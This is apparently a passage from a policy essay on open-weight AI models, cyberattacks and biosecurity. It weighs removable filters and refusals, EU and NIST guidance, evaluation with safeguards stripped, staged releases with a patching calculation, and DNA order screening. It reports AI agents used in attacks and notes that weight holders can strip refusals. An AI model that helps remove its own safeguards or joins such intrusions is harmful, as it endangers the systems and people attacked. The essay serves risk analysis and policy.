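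Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This shows attackers using freely available AI tools, although open-source agent software can also run on a closed model. An experimental OpenAI model whose weights were never public carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe expects the larger effect to come from organised crime. He argues that no single task holds most criminal groups back, but that private AI agents could help them with many tasks at once. He imagines criminals only occasionally supervising teams of agents that break into networks and spread through them. If he is right, the first sign might be a gradual rise in ordinary ransomware and fraud, which would be harder to attribute to AI than one spectacular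 attack.

Defenders have gained from the same abilities. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. It also offers to scan the code of open-source projects. Anthropic says trusted organisations using Mythos Preview have found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues criticise Z.ai but accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too.

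It is hard to say whether attackers or defenders gain more. A defender usually has the source code and permission to test it, and one repair can protect every customer who installs it. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and an attacker needs only one machine whose owner hasn't installed the repair. Large software companies can probably keep up with the repairs, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source library may get two hundred AI-written bug reports in a week and have time to read only ten.

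None of these gains depends on optional safeguards. A defender looking for flaws often wants the filters off, as Hugging Face did during its investigation. A developer arguing for publishing a model like GLM-5.3 therefore has to point to the help it gives defenders, and can't also claim that its filters will keep attackers out.

### Credit for removable safeguards in release rules

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on the most capable models, which covers risks such as biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. Signatories promise safety measures that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and they must take account of how they release the model. The Code accepts tools that a developer offers to others as one possible safety measure. But an attacker who downloads the weights can remove a filter without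 fine-tuning the model, so a signatory would have trouble relying on an optional filter against these risks.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, issued draft guidance on misuse in January 2025. The guidance, which is also voluntary, advises developers to consider how much a model adds to what people can already do, and warns them that they have few ways to undo a release of weights. By August 2026 the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-weight models, according to Axios.

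The two documents largely leave developers to judge how much a removable safeguard should count. Developers could compare the resources needed to remove it with those the attacker has. By that measure, an optional filter should count for nothing against anyone who holds the weights. GLM-5.3's refusals might count for a little in the first few days after a release, until someone publishes a copy with the refusals removed, and missing expert knowledge would count for more.

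An evaluator could test each model twice. For harm to ordinary users, the fair test uses the product as deployers will probably run it, including any filters that are on by default. For weapons and cyberattack, the fair test uses the model without filters, after a determined attempt to strip its other safeguards and retrain it. CAISI already does part of the second test by switching off the filters around closed models when it measures their cyber ability, but it leaves the trained refusals in. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss by removing the refusals as well.

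A single overall safety score would hide the difference between a model with excellent optional filters but dangerous biological capabilities and a harmless model with no filters, since both could get a respectable average.

### Controls that still work

The surest control is to withhold the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most capable hacking models closed and require organisations to register before using them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with Z.ai's temporary guardrails. But withholding a model shuts out researchers and small firms that can't get approval, and it achieves less if a competitor publishes a similar model a few months later.

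A staged release is a compromise in which the developer first gives the model to selected defenders, lets them find and repair flaws, and then publishes the weights. How much this helps depends on how fast people install the repairs. For example, if software companies immediately fix the flaws defenders find, but only half of the remaining vulnerable machines get the fix every two months, the share still exposed after t months is 0.5^(t/2).

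| What changes | Months before attackers have a similar model | Time for half the machines to get the fix | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 2 months | 25% |
| Developer delays the weights by two weeks | 4.5 | 2 months | 21% |
| Developer delays the weights by three months | 7 | 2 months | 9% |
| Owners install fixes twice as fast | 4 | 1 month | 6% |

In this example, doubling the speed of patching helps more than a three-month delay, and it also protects against attackers who use a different model. But it is harder to arrange, because one company can postpone a release, while faster patching takes work from millions of owners, some of whom run hospital equipment that they can't easily switch off.

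A column in Lawfare argues that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and that they put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing government and corporate systems.

For cybersecurity that may well be right in the long run, but a delay of a few months is still useful if people spend it repairing software. The argument is much weaker for biology, because a software company can send out a fix within days, whereas a new vaccine takes months at best, and then people have to receive it. This strengthens the case for withholding a model that could really help a novice make a pathogen, even if others will eventually catch up.

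Biological weapons require physical materials, which gives defenders one advantage. Many would-be weapon makers would have to order DNA from a company that makes it to order. The company can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Because the company controls these checks, they work whichever model the customer used, even if he removed its refusals.

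The customer can still split a sequence between several suppliers, look for a company that doesn't screen its orders, or buy a machine that makes DNA in his own laboratory. He may also be able to work from a natural sample and order nothing. Governments can close some of these gaps by requiring every supplier and every maker of these machines to screen.
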